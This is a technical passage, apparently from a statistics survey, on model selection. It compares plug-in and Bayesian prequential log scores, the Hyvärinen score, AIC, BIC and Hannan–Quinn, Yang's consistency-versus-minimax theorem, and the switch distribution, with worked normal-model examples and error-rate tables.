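The plug-in forecast for M1 is N(m,1), where m is the posterior mean under the N(0,1) prior. The Bayesian forecast has the same mean, but its variance is 1 + 1/(t+1) after t measurements. If the measurements are 1, 2 and 0, in that order, M1's lead over M0 is 0.375 with plug-in forecasts, while the log Bayes factor is 0.432. Unlike the Bayes factor, the plug-in score depends on the order of the data, and the lead becomes 0.444 if the measurements arrive as 0, 2, 1.

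When M0 is true, M1's expected log score minus M0's is almost the same with plug-in forecasts as with Bayesian ones. The difference is −1.78 at n = 100 and −4.07 at n = 10,000 with plug-in forecasts, and −1.81 and −4.11 with Bayesian forecasts. The plug-in rule overfits in about 4% of samples at n = 100 and 0.3% at n = 10,000, slightly more often than the Bayes factor.

The scores separate when the model is wrong. Grünwald and de Rooij (2005), in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, study one-parameter exponential families, which include the normal distribution with known variance, the Poisson and the geometric. They compare each score with that of the distribution in the model closest to the truth. Estimating the parameter adds about ½·log n to the Bayesian score, but the plug-in score increases by

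½ · (variance of the data / variance of the closest distribution) · log n.

(For some families, the variances are those of a function of the data, such as its square.)

In the running example, suppose the measurements have mean zero but variance v instead of 1. The estimated mean after t measurements has variance v/t, which lowers the expected log score of the next plug-in forecast by about v/(2t). The error in the estimate also lowers the Bayesian forecast's score, but because that forecast is wider, it loses less from the noise in the new measurement, and the two effects cancel. Widening the forecast still lowers its score by about 1/(2t), which doesn't depend on v.

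Both models are wrong unless v = 1, but M0 is the better choice because θ adds nothing. The table shows how often each rule selects M1.

| Variance v | Plug-in cost of θ | Plug-in, n = 100 | Bayes factor, n = 100 | Plug-in, n = 10,000 | Bayes factor, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.125·log n | 4% | 0.002% | 0.3% | 1 × 10^(−7)% |
| 1 | 0.5·log n | 4% | 3.1% | 0.3% | 0.24% |
| 4 | 2·log n | 4% | 28% | 0.3% | 13% |

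The plug-in rule's error doesn't depend on v, because multiplying every measurement by a constant multiplies the score difference by the constant's square, which leaves its sign unchanged. With v = 4, ordinary noise counts as evidence of an effect in the Bayes factor, whose error falls only slightly faster than n^(−1/8), so the plug-in rule's larger penalty is an advantage. With v = 0.25, the Bayes factor overfits far less often.

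For models that don't overlap, Grünwald and de Rooij argue that plug-in scores usually make selection worse, even when one model is true. They consider the Poisson and geometric families for count data. If the counts are Poisson with mean 5, their variance is 5, while the closest geometric distribution has variance 30. Estimating the parameter then lowers the geometric model's plug-in log score by only (1/12)·log n, but lowers the true Poisson model's by ½·log n. At n = 100, this gives the wrong model an advantage of about 1.9. Each count adds about 0.5 on average to the evidence for the Poisson model, so about four counts offset this advantage.

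If the counts are geometric, the bias instead helps the true model, because the Poisson model incurs a penalty of 3·log n. The bias grows only like log n, so it matters most in small and moderate samples. De Rooij and Grünwald (2006) found in *An Empirical Study of MDL Model Selection with Infinite Parametric Complexity* that choosing the better-fitting model without any correction selects the Poisson too often in small samples. Grünwald and de Rooij report that the plug-in score's error rate fell more slowly in experiments than those of the other log-score methods they considered.

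A better estimate of the parameter doesn't remove the problem. Grünwald and Kotłowski (2010), in *Prequential Plug-In Codes that Achieve Optimal Redundancy Rates*, prove that, for nearly all one-parameter exponential families, any plug-in forecast that stays inside the model can add more than ½·log n to the log loss when the model is wrong. They fix this by moving the forecast slightly outside the model. For M1, this means multiplying the plug-in density after t measurements by 1 + (x−m)²/(2t) and rescaling the result to integrate to one. The change moves a little probability into the tails, much as Bayesian averaging does, and brings the added loss back to ½·log n. In the example with v = 4, however, it would also remove the extra penalty that kept overfitting rare.

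The main exception is a series of independent yes-or-no outcomes with a constant success rate, because the one-parameter model then contains every possible distribution. For a single such outcome, averaging the forecast over the posterior gives the same probability as plugging in the posterior mean. The two methods can differ when we forecast several outcomes together. In an example from *Martingale Posterior Predictive Coherence* (2026), the probability that the next two outcomes are both failures is 37.5% when averaged over the posterior, but 34.0% when the posterior mean is plugged in. The plug-in forecast's log score is worse by about 0.0026 on average over the posterior.

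## The Hyvärinen score added up one observation at a time

A log-score rule is consistent if it forecasts each measurement from the earlier ones, but it overfits at a constant rate if it forecasts each one from all the others. Likewise, the prequential Hyvärinen score is consistent for M0 and M1, but the batch score isn't, because it is another form of leave-one-out cross-validation.

### The batch score is leave-one-out cross-validation

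The batch score depends on how the joint log density changes when we vary one measurement at a time. The joint density is the density of the other measurements times the leave-one-out forecast, which is the density of this measurement given the others. Only the forecast changes as we vary the measurement, so the joint log density and the log of the forecast have the same first and second derivatives. The batch score therefore equals the sum of the Hyvärinen scores of the leave-one-out forecasts.

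With the same measurements, 1, 2 and 0, but now a flat prior on θ, M1's leave-one-out forecasts are N(1, 1.5), N(0.5, 1.5) and N(1.5, 1.5). Their scores are −1.33, −0.33 and −0.33, which add up to −2. The batch formula for linear models, (R − 2(n−p)σ²)/σ⁴, gives the same result, since R = 2 and n − p = 2.

Dawid and Musio point out that this formula is equivalent to AIC when all the models have the same known variance. Multiplying it by σ² gives R/σ² + 2p − 2n, and the last term is the same for every model. M1 therefore scores better than M0 when z² exceeds 2, and the batch score overfits in 15.7% of samples at every n. If σ² has to be estimated, the batch formula changes, but the large-sample threshold is still 2.

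### Where the log n penalty comes from

Dawid and Musio restore consistency by scoring one forecast at a time. For a linear model with p coefficients, flat priors and known σ², their argument has four steps.

1. The forecast of measurement i from the earlier ones has variance k²σ². The factor k² is above one because the coefficients are only estimates, and it approaches one as i grows.
2. Divide each forecast error by k and call the result Z. If the model is true, the Z values are independent with variance σ², and their squares add up to R.
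3. The batch score is the sum of (Z²/σ² − 2)/σ² over the forecasts. The prequential score is the same sum, except that each term is divided by k².
4. If the model is true, Z²/σ² − 2 averages −1, so each forecast lowers the total, which is good for the model. Dividing by k² removes a share of about p/i of this reward. Over n measurements the lost rewards add up to about p·(log n)/σ².

The table shows the calculation for M1 with the measurements 1, 2 and 0. A flat prior gives no usable forecast of the first measurement, so M1's score for that measurement is zero.

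| Next measurement | M1's forecast | Batch term | 1/k² | Prequential term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | N(1, 2) | −1.5 | 1/2 | −0.75 |
| 0 | N(1.5, 1.5) | −0.5 | 2/3 | −0.33 |
| Total | | −2 | | −1.08 |

M0 has no parameters to estimate, so its score is −1 either way. M1 therefore scores better than M0 by 1 under the batch score, but by only 0.08 under the prequential score.

For M0 and M1, we can work out the selection rule exactly. The prequential score selects M1 when z² exceeds about log n + 1.58, give or take a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1.1. This amount depends on the order of the measurements but is independent of z. The rule therefore resembles BIC with a slightly higher, noisy threshold.

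| Rule | Overfitting, n = 100 | Overfitting, n = 10,000 | Underfitting, θ = 0.5, n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch Hyvärinen score | 15.7% | 15.7% | 0.017% |
| Prequential Hyvärinen score | 1.8% | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| BIC | 3.2% | 0.24% | 0.22% |

The prequential score's overfitting error falls at the same rate as BIC's, in proportion to 1/√(n·log n), and in large samples it is a little over half the size of BIC's. So the score keeps the main advantage of a Bayes factor while allowing a flat prior.

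The noise in the threshold is a drawback, however. If n = 100 and z = 2.5, the score selects M1 for roughly half of the orderings of the data and M0 for the rest. Shao and colleagues suggest averaging the score over random orderings when the data have no natural order, though this takes more computation.

### Unequal penalties

Dawid and Musio extend the argument to an unknown variance, with an analysis they call "indicative, rather than fully rigorous". Estimating σ² raises the prequential score by about 2(log n)/σ². If both models estimate the variance, this increase cancels in the comparison, and the smaller true model still scores better by (log n)/σ² per extra coefficient.

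The result also shows that the Hyvärinen score penalises a variance parameter twice as heavily as a coefficient. The log Bayes factor penalises either by ½·log n. This difference matters in the comparison below of two models with one parameter each.

### When the rival model is wrong

The penalties grow only like log n, so they can't protect a model that keeps making the same mistake. Suppose the true variance is σ₁² and the rival assumes σ₂². Dawid and Musio show that the rival's expected score then gets worse by about

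(σ₁² − σ₂²)² / (σ₁²σ₂⁴)

per measurement, even if its mean is right. If the data come from N(0,1), for example, M1 contains the truth and the single distribution N(0, 1.21) doesn't. The false model loses only 0.03 per measurement, but M1 has to estimate θ. On average, the false model has the better score until about n = 195, after which M1's lead grows in proportion to n.

They warn that the score can eventually select a false, simpler model that has the right variance and a nearly correct mean. This happens if the sum of its squared errors in the mean, over all measurements, grows more slowly than σ²·log n for each parameter the simpler model leaves out. With σ² = 1, one parameter left out and n = 10,000, the threshold is 9.2, or a typical error of 0.03 per measurement.

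The total grows this slowly only if the errors shrink over time. If the error for measurement i is c/√i, the squared errors add up to about c²·log n, and the score keeps selecting the false model when c is below σ. If the error is constant, however small, the total grows in proportion to n, and the score eventually selects the true model.

The log Bayes factor has the same weakness in Dawid and Musio's setting. It gains about half the total squared error divided by σ² and loses ½·log n for each extra parameter, so the break-even point is the same to leading order. Dawid and Musio instead contrast the two methods, saying that the log Bayes factor selects the true model whenever the total squared error grows without limit.

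### The puzzle of the boxplots

The comment by Grazian and colleagues that reported the fourfold difference in growth also included boxplots of the batch score. They simulated 1,000 data sets with n = 100 and σ² = 10, and compared seven nested linear models with zero to six regressors. They repeated this with four true models and reported that the method "is always able to choose the right model", with increasing certainty as the sample grew, a success that puzzled Dawid and Musio.

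The equivalence with AIC lets us predict how often the true model has the lowest batch score of the seven. The table shows this frequency for uncorrelated regressors with mean square 1 and coefficients of 1.

| Regressors in the true model | Right choice, n = 100 | Right choice as n grows |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 1 | 71% | 73% |
| 3 | 73% | 76% |
| 5 | 81% | 84% |

The batch score should therefore have chosen the wrong model in about 20% to 30% of the samples, and a larger n would have helped very little.

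The likely explanation is that the boxplots show the distribution of each model's score over all the simulated data sets, not how often the true model has the lowest score. Leaving out a needed regressor raises the average score by 0.9, which is easy to see. Adding a useless one raises it by only 0.1, while the score of any one model varies between data sets with a standard deviation of about 1.4. Because the true model has the lowest average, the plots can suggest that the score selects it reliably even if a larger model has the lowest score in many of the data sets. Counting how often each model was selected would have settled the question.

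### Models that aren't linear

Shao and colleagues proved consistency for a much wider class of models, but only when the models are non-nested or at most one of them is true. The Fisher divergence is the average squared difference between the slopes of two log densities. For independent data, they proved that the difference in prequential scores, divided by n, converges to the difference between the models' Fisher divergences from the truth. If only one model is true, its lead therefore grows in proportion to n.

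They describe the theorem's assumptions as strong. For instance, the densities must be smooth and the posterior must concentrate on a single parameter value. A second theorem covers hidden Markov models.

If two nested models are both true, both divergences are zero and the theorem doesn't determine which model has the better score. Shao and colleagues base a conjecture about this case on splitting the prequential score into two sums. The first adds up the score of each measurement, averaged over the posterior, and the second adds up the posterior variance of the slope of the log density. In M1 the slope at x is θ − x, so its variance after t measurements is the posterior variance of θ, which is 1/t under a flat prior. These variances add up to about log n. They conjecture that, in general, the smaller true model's score is better by a positive constant times log n, provided the extra parameters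 don't interact with the others in a certain way.

The nested case still had no general proof as of the most recent discussions. Jewson and Rossell noted in 2022 that it rested on a conjecture, and the July 2026 revision of *On a fast consistent selection of nested models* (Bian, Chan and colleagues, 2025) still called it unclear. Dawid and Musio's argument covers normal linear models. Beyond these, Shao and colleagues offer a heuristic derivation and simulations. In one simulation, they generated 1,000 financial returns from a model in which a single random factor drives volatility, and compared it with a larger, two-factor model. Both the Hyvärinen score and the Bayes factor selected the smaller model.

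Bian and colleagues avoid the problem by not using prequential scores. They fit each model by optimising its Hyvärinen score, reverse the sign so that higher is better, and multiply the average score by a factor that shrinks as the number of parameters k grows. The factor exp(−2k/n) makes the rule equivalent to AIC for M0 and M1 in large samples. The factor n^(−k/n) makes it equivalent to BIC, and they prove that this version is consistent for nested models under regularity conditions.

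They tested both factors on time series with heavy-tailed noise, in which each value depends on the previous three. The candidate models used between one and ten previous values.

| Length of series | Right choice with exp(−2k/n) | Right choice with n^(−k/n) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 52% |
| 3,000 | 28% | 81% |
| 5,000 | 29% | 88% |

The heavier penalty clearly helps, though the method still selected the wrong model in 12 of the 100 longest series. The method also takes much less computation, because it fits each model once. A prequential score needs a new posterior after every measurement, and Shao and colleagues report that one run took about five hours for each of their volatility models.

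### Four normal examples

Shao and colleagues illustrated their theorem with the overlapping models N(θ,1) and N(0,v). The table gives each criterion's theoretical growth per measurement, with positive numbers favouring N(θ,1).

| Data | True models | Hyvärinen score difference | Log Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| N(1,1) | N(θ,1) | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| N(0,5) | N(0,v) | −3.2 | −1.2 |
| N(4,3) | Neither | −1.05 | 0.47 |
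| N(0,1) | Both | 0 | 0 |

When exactly one model is true, both criteria select it, and simulations with 1,000 measurements matched the predicted slopes.

For data from N(0,1), the prequential Hyvärinen score should favor N(θ,1) by about log n, because its penalty is about log n for the unknown mean and 2·log n for the unknown variance. Shao and colleagues conclude instead that neither model prevails, since both slopes are zero and the models have the same number of parameters. Their conclusion is right for the Bayes factor. Choosing N(θ,1) isn't an error, because both models contain the truth, but it shows that the score's penalty for complexity depends on more than the number of parameters.

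The third example, with data from N(4,3), is more troubling. The best version of N(θ,1) is N(4,1), which has the right mean but is too narrow. The best version of N(0,v) is N(0,19), which has the wrong mean and a large variance to compensate. The Bayes factor selects the first model and the Hyvärinen score selects the second, and both choices become more decisive with more data.

These two distributions fit the data poorly in different ways. The central 95% interval of N(4,1) contains only 74% of the data. The same interval of N(0,19) contains more than 99%, but N(0,19) puts half its probability below zero, where only 1% of the data fall.

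The Hyvärinen score ranks N(0,19) above N(4,1) because it compares the slopes of log densities. The log density of N(4,1) is too steep almost everywhere, and that of N(0,19) is too flat, but the excess steepness is the larger error. Shao and colleagues' general boundary implies that the score favours N(0,v) whenever the true variance is at least 2, no matter how far the true mean is from zero. With data from N(1000,3), it would rank a distribution centred on zero with a variance of about a million above N(1000,1). Few users would want that result, which is a strong reason to check the selected model's forecasts before relying on it.

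### Counts

The Hyvärinen score uses derivatives, so it doesn't apply directly to counts. Shao and colleagues replace the derivatives with differences between the probabilities of neighbouring counts. *A Note on Bayesian Model Selection for Discrete Data* (Dawid, Musio and Columbu, 2017) uses a family of scores based on the ratios of those probabilities. Constant factors cancel in these ratios, so the scores can also be used with improper priors.

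Dawid and colleagues simulated counts from a Poisson distribution with mean 10 and from a negative binomial distribution with mean 9 and variance 10. In both cases, the true model's average lead in prequential score grew linearly. Even at n = 1,000, though, the wrong model had a non-negligible chance of scoring better.

That isn't necessarily a fault of the score. When the data are Poisson with mean 10, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the closest negative binomial is only 0.003 per observation. By a normal approximation, selecting the model with the higher maximised likelihood would also be wrong in about 10% of samples at n = 1,000.

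Shao and colleagues applied their version to 41 pairs of red kangaroo counts from New South Wales, comparing three nested models of population growth. Both the Hyvärinen score and the log score selected the simplest model, a random walk. Widening the prior on the growth rate from (−10, 10) to (−100, 100) divided the middle model's marginal likelihood by about ten, but any change in its Hyvärinen score was too small to distinguish from simulation noise. The method was motivated by this lower sensitivity to the width of the prior.

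### One outlier in a hundred values

Hans and Peruggia simulated 100 time series, and both scores chose the right model in all of them. After they added 7 to one value in each series, the Hyvärinen score chose the wrong model in 50 series and the log score did so in 10.

Their explanation is that the Hyvärinen score divides squared forecast errors by the square of the variance, while the log score divides them by the variance. The Hyvärinen score therefore penalizes a large error much more in a model with small variance than in one with large variance. The true model had noise variance 1 and the false one had 4.

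A calculation closely reproduces their results. The table gives the true model's expected lead across the 100 forecasts in each series and how much of that lead the outlier removes.

| | Hyvärinen score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| Expected lead on clean data | 57.6 | 34.5 |
| Expected loss from the outlier | 58.2 | 24.4 |
| Expected lead that remains | −0.6 | 10.1 |

The true model keeps almost none of its lead under the Hyvärinen score, so it should lose about half the time, and it did. Under the log score, it keeps about 30% of its lead, which is enough to win in most samples.

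Dawid and Musio replied that the outlier affected only two of the 100 terms in the score. They accepted that the Hyvärinen score is less robust than some other proper scores, and that allowing improper priors may conflict with protecting against outliers.

A single outlier doesn't affect consistency, because it reduces the true model's lead by a fixed amount, while that lead keeps growing as observations are added. In a series twice as long, both scores would usually select the true model. But if one value in every 90 had an error of 7, the Hyvärinen score would select the model with variance 4 however long the series was, while the log score would still select the model that is right for the clean data.

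## Small effects and the cost of consistency

The error rates so far are for a fixed true parameter as n grows, but smaller effects take larger samples to detect. BIC detects θ = 0.1 in half of all samples at about n = 650, and θ = 0.01 at about n = 117,000. AIC reaches the same detection rate at about n = 200 and n = 20,000, respectively.

### An effect of two standard errors

To compare rules on small effects, statisticians let the effect shrink as n grows. The true θ doesn't depend on n. They do this because at any sample size some real effects are just large enough to be worth looking for, and the analyst doesn't know whether θ is one of them.

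The standard error of the sample mean is 1/√n. If θ = 2/√n, then z has mean 2 and variance 1 at every n, so the evidence never gets stronger. The table shows how often each rule selects M1.

| n | AIC | Hannan–Quinn | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 72% | 60% | 44% |
| 10,000 | 72% | 46% | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 72% | 39% | 4% |

AIC's chance of detecting the effect stays the same because its threshold does. The other two rules' chances tend to zero.

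A rule with threshold c(n) misses a positive effect when z is below √c(n). To detect the effect in 95% of samples, z needs a mean 1.64 above the cut-off, so the smallest effect the rule can reliably detect is

(√c(n) + 1.64) / √n.

At n = 10,000, the smallest effect that each rule reliably detects is 0.031 for AIC, 0.038 for Hannan–Quinn and 0.047 for BIC. In large samples, these limits are of order 1/√n, √(log log n / n) and √(log n / n), respectively. BIC's higher threshold protects against overfitting but also makes it miss more small effects. AIC needs about 4,300 measurements to detect an effect of 0.047 as reliably as BIC does with 10,000.

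Every selection rule faces this trade-off. At n = 10,000, BIC has an overfitting error of 0.24%. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no rule with that error rate can detect a positive effect of two standard errors in more than 21% of samples. Reaching 21% requires a one-sided rule, which would almost never detect a negative effect.

### Pointwise and uniform convergence

Consistency is pointwise, since it only requires the error to vanish for each fixed θ. Uniform convergence would require a single sample size that brings the error below a target, such as 1%, for every θ.

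BIC's underfitting error converges to zero uniformly over effects of at least 0.1 in either direction, because the error is always largest at θ = ±0.1. No rule's underfitting error converges to zero uniformly over all nonzero effects unless the rule nearly always overfits when M0 is true. As θ approaches zero with n fixed, the data become indistinguishable from data generated by M0, so the probability of selecting M0 approaches its value under M0. The worst-case underfitting error is therefore at least one minus the overfitting error. At n = 10,000, this lower bound is 84% for AIC and 99.8% for BIC.

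Consistent rules also miss effects that are not vanishingly small relative to the noise. AIC detects an effect of five standard errors more than 99.9% of the time at every n. BIC's chance of detecting it falls below one half at about n = 72 billion and tends to zero as n grows. The chance of detection tends to zero under any consistent rule, for an effect of any fixed number of standard errors, because the best achievable chance falls to zero as the overfitting error does.

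### Yang's theorem

M0 is nearly right when the effect is small. To measure how much harm missing the effect does, suppose we estimate θ after selecting a model, using zero if we selected M0 and the sample mean if we selected M1. The risk of this estimate is its squared error averaged over samples. Half the risk is the expected loss in log score when we plug the estimate into a forecast of a new measurement.

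Without model selection, the sample mean has risk 1/n for every θ, and no estimator has a lower worst-case risk. The table gives the worst-case risk over all θ, multiplied by n.

| Rule | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always M1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AIC | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Hannan–Quinn | 2.1 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| BIC | 2.8 | 5.2 | 7.7 |

If M0 is true, the ranking reverses, and at n = 10,000 the risk multiplied by n is 0.57 for AIC and 0.03 for BIC.

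Statisticians call a method minimax-rate optimal if its worst-case risk is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. AIC has this property here, but BIC doesn't. Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no rule for choosing between two nested linear regressions with normal errors can be both consistent and minimax-rate optimal.

Yang (2008) gave a quantitative version in a later talk, *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination*. If the overfitting error falls like q, the worst-case risk is at least of order log(1/q)/n. We can see why for M0 and M1 in three steps.

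1. A rule that selects M1 when z is outside ±u has an overfitting error of roughly exp(−u²/2), so u² is about 2·log(1/q).
2. If θ = u/√n, the rule selects M0 in about half of all samples and estimates θ as zero.
3. The squared error in those samples is θ² = u²/n, so the risk is at least about half of that, or log(1/q)/n.

This lower bound on the worst-case risk is higher for rules whose overfitting error falls faster. Under the inverse-moment priors, the overfitting error falls like exp(−c√n), so the worst-case risk can't fall faster than 1/√n.

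Yang also showed that averaging the models doesn't help. Suppose n = 1,000,000 and z = 3. With the N(0,1) prior and even prior odds, M1 has a posterior probability of only 8%, so the averaged estimate of θ is about a twelfth of the sample mean. If the true effect is three standard errors, averaging is nearly as bad as selecting M0.

A conventional test at the 5% level also does poorly on this measure. In the running example, its worst-case risk is 2.5/n at every sample size, and Yang (2007), in *Prediction/Estimation with Simple Linear Models*, also found that it performs poorly for estimation. He disputed the common advice that BIC is good when the true model has a fixed, finite number of parameters, and the running example supports him. One of its two models is always true, yet at n = 10,000 BIC gives a less accurate estimate than AIC whenever θ is more than about 1.1 standard errors from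 zero.

Some methods use the data to choose between AIC and BIC. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) shows that such a choice can be asymptotically efficient both when a candidate model is true and when the truth is too complex for any of them. This doesn't contradict Yang's theorem, because this efficiency is pointwise, meaning that it concerns each fixed truth separately and the sample size needed can depend on that truth.

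The same conflict arises in mixture models. *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models* (2025) compares a model with one parameter to one with three, measuring risk by the squared Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of two densities. A sufficiently large AIC-type penalty achieves the minimax risk. With BIC, or any other penalty that meets the paper's conditions for consistency, the worst-case risk exceeds the minimax risk by a factor that grows without bound.

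Consistent selection requires giving up more power to detect small effects when there are many candidate models. *A Unified Descriptive-Complexity Framework for Model Selection under Correlated Designs* (2026) notes that a penalty based only on the number of parameters may be too weak when the number of models is exponentially large. With 1,000 useless regressors and independent estimates, BIC would include 2.4 of them on average at n = 10,000. Adding 2·log(1,000) to the threshold for each regressor would exclude nearly all of them, but an effect would then have to be 4.8 standard errors, rather than 3.0, to have an even chance of detection.

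The 2026 paper aims for both consistent selection and an oracle guarantee on risk. Such guarantees usually compare a method's risk with that of the best candidate plus an allowance for complexity. If the allowance grows with n, a consistent rule can satisfy the guarantee without reaching the minimax rate, so this would not contradict Yang's theorem.

### Estimates made after selection

Some regression methods select variables and estimate their coefficients in one step. Proponents often cite these methods' "oracle property", meaning that in large samples the estimates are distributed as if the analyst had known which coefficients were zero. Leeb and Pötscher (2007) called this property "too good to be true" in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*.

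Joseph Hodges's estimator equals the sample mean when that lies outside ±n^(−1/4), and zero otherwise. In the limit, it does at least as well as the sample mean for each fixed true mean θ, and far better at θ = 0. But at n = 10,000, where the cut-off is ±0.1, or ten standard errors, its risk at θ of about 0.088 is 69 times that of the sample mean.

Leeb and Pötscher proved that, for every estimator that finds the true zeros with probability approaching one, the worst-case risk multiplied by n goes to infinity. When θ = 0, the estimate is exactly zero with probability approaching one. By a property called contiguity, if an event's probability goes to zero under θ = 0, it also goes to zero under θ = s/√n, for any fixed s. So the estimate is also zero with probability approaching one when θ = s/√n, and the risk multiplied by n is at least about s². Since s can be as large as we like, the worst-case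 value of this product goes to infinity.

The argument also holds for other measures of loss and for most standard models. In regressions with several coefficients, the problem arises near any parameter value with at least one zero coefficient. *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection* (2016) presents this last point as going beyond Leeb and Pötscher, but Leeb and Pötscher had already noted it for squared error.

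Leeb and Pötscher also repeated a simulation that other researchers had used to promote one such method, SCAD (smoothly clipped absolute deviation). The original simulation used a single set of eight coefficients, five of them exactly zero. They moved the coefficients away from these values by multiples of 1/√n and found that SCAD could perform rather poorly. When they tuned it to find the zeros, its worst-case performance relative to ordinary maximum likelihood declined as the sample grew.

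Model selection can also reduce the coverage of confidence intervals when effects are small. Leeb and Pötscher (2005), in *Model Selection and Inference*, call it a myth that consistent selection has no effect on later inference in large samples. Suppose an analyst reports θ = 0 after selecting M0, and the usual 95% interval after selecting M1. For any fixed nonzero θ, the probability that the reported result covers the true value approaches 95% as n grows. But if θ is two standard errors from zero at each sample size, the coverage after selection by BIC is 13% at n = 10,000 and 2% at n = 1,000,000. After selection by AIC, it is 70% at both sample sizes.

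An analyst who could estimate how much the selected estimate varies between samples could widen the interval to match, but Leeb and Pötscher discuss an impossibility result for estimating this variation. It is difficult in the running example because the estimate's distribution depends on θ√n, which z estimates only to within about one unit. When θ√n is close to BIC's cut-off, the estimate is zero in about half of all samples and at least √(log n / n) in nearly all the rest, so its distribution has two separate parts, however large n is.

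### The catch-up phenomenon

Bayes factors miss small effects for the same reason as BIC. *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij, 2008) explains this in terms of forecasts. A larger model often forecasts worse than a smaller one at first because it has more parameters to learn. Once it has learned them it forecasts better, but its total log score still includes the early losses, so it overtakes the smaller model in total score much later than in forecast accuracy.

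In the running example, estimating θ worsens the log score of M1's forecast after t measurements by about 1/(2t), while M0's error worsens the score of each of its forecasts by θ²/2. M1 therefore starts to forecast better at about t = 1/θ². The table shows how long M1's total score, with the N(0,1) prior, takes on average to catch up with M0's.

| θ | M1 forecasts better from | M0's largest lead | M1 has the better total from |
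|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | n ≈ 100 | 1.3 | n ≈ 530 |
| 0.01 | n ≈ 10,000 | 3.6 | n ≈ 106,000 |
| 0.001 | n ≈ 1,000,000 | 5.9 | n ≈ 15.6 million |

Catching up takes 5 times the sample size in the first row and 16 times in the last. AIC has no such delay. The average of z² is 1 + nθ², so it passes AIC's threshold of 2 exactly when nθ² = 1, which is also when M1 starts to forecast better.

Van Erven and colleagues demonstrate the phenomenon on the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*. One model forecasts each character from the previous character, and the other from the previous two. The simpler model forecasts better for about the first 100,000 characters and builds a lead of about 40,000 bits (units of log score with base-2 logarithms). The other model then gains an average of 0.19 bits per character, but the Bayes factor favours the simpler model until the totals cross at about 310,000 characters.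 Averaging the two models over their posterior probabilities doesn't help, because the average behaves like the simpler model until then.

### Switching between models

Their remedy is the switch distribution, which puts a prior on sequences of models, such as "use the first model for 100,000 characters, then the second", rather than on which model is true. It averages the forecasts of all such sequences, weighted by how well each has predicted so far. To select a model, the analyst picks the one most likely to be in use for the next observation. An algorithm does this in time proportional to n times the number of models.

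A switch adds to the log loss because the prior has to spread its probability over many possible switch times. Under one suggested prior, a switch at time t has probability 1/(t(t+1)), so a switch after 100,000 characters adds about 33 bits, which is trivial next to a lead of 40,000 bits.

Van Erven and colleagues prove that selection by switching is consistent under conditions only slightly stronger than those for Bayes factors. The prior has to favour sequences with few switches, so that the method eventually stays with one model. They also prove that the total log score is at most a constant worse than that of ordinary Bayesian averaging.

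The gains are greatest when the best model keeps getting larger. In one example from van Erven and colleagues, the data come from a smooth density, and the models are histograms with different numbers of bins. The best number of bins grows like n^(1/3), so a Bayesian average repeatedly has to catch up. The switch distribution's worst-case total loss grows like n^(1/3), which is the best possible order. Earlier work suggests an extra factor of (log n)^(2/3) for Bayesian averaging, though van Erven and colleagues had no formal proof.

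This combination of consistency and optimal risk seems to contradict Yang's theorem, but van Erven and colleagues suspect that the two are compatible because their measure of risk differs from Yang's. They add up the losses at all sample sizes up to n for the same truth, while Yang takes the worst truth separately at each sample size. An effect of 0.01 is hard to handle only while n is roughly between 10,000 and 100,000. The effects that are hard to handle change with n, and no single effect stays hard for long enough to change the order of growth of its total loss.

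The phenomenon is also a problem for anyone who takes the prior literally. If the data came from the Bayesian average, the probability that another forecaster would beat it by k bits or more is at most 2^(−k), so a lead of 40,000 bits would have a probability of at most 2^(−40,000). Some Bayesians told van Erven and colleagues that the models or priors must therefore be bad and should be replaced. Van Erven and colleagues agreed that better models are preferable, but replied that people often have to work with the imperfect ones they have.

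### The switch criterion for two nested models

Van der Pas and Grünwald studied a simplified version for two nested models, M0 and M1. It compares M0's forecasts with a mixture that uses M0's forecasts up to some time t and M1's from then on, averaged over a prior on t. They allow t to be 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and one of their priors gives t = 2^i the probability 1/((i+1)(i+2)). The criterion selects M1 when the mixture has the better total log score.

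If B(t) is the ordinary Bayes factor for M1 after t measurements, switching at time t gives a Bayes factor of B(n)/B(t−1). Dividing by B(t−1) cancels M1's early losses, so the penalty falls from ½·log n to about ½·log(n/t), plus a term of order log log n for the switch.

Van der Pas and Grünwald prove that the switch criterion's worst-case risk is at most of order (log log n)/n for nested exponential families, compared with (log n)/n for Bayes factors. The criterion detects effects of order √(log log n / n) with probability approaching one. Hannan–Quinn achieves the same order of worst-case risk, and by Yang's theorem no consistent rule can reach 1/n.

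With one extra parameter, the switch criterion's advantage over the Bayes factor appears slowly as n grows. By an approximate calculation for M0 and M1, the switch criterion requires z² to exceed about 7.7 at n = 10,000, compared with 9.2 for the Bayes factor. At n = 1,000,000, the thresholds are 10.5 and 13.8. The switch criterion therefore detects an effect of two standard errors about 22% of the time instead of 15% at the smaller sample size, and 11% instead of 4% at the larger. It also selects M1 more often when M0 is true, about 0.5% of the time instead of 0.24% at the smaller sample size, and 0.1% instead of 0.02% at the larger. M0's lead in this example is only a few units of log score, hardly more than the penalty for a switch. With many extra parameters, the lead is much larger, but the penalty stays the same.

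Van der Pas and Grünwald found the same ordering in simulations that tested whether a variance was 1, with 2,500 measurements. BIC was the slowest to select the larger model when it was true and the fastest to settle on the smaller one. The switch criterion and Hannan–Quinn fell between BIC and AIC, and Hannan–Quinn selected the larger model slightly more often than the switch criterion did.

A rule can be consistent with a threshold of lower order than log log n, and so come closer to the minimax rate. One could select M1 when z² exceeds log log log n, for instance. At n = 1,000,000, however, this rule overfits in 33% of samples, and it overfits less often than AIC only once n has more than 700 digits. It also isn't almost surely consistent, so it keeps returning to the wrong model as data accumulate. The law of the iterated logarithm implies that no almost surely consistent rule can have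 a worst-case risk below the order (log log n)/n.

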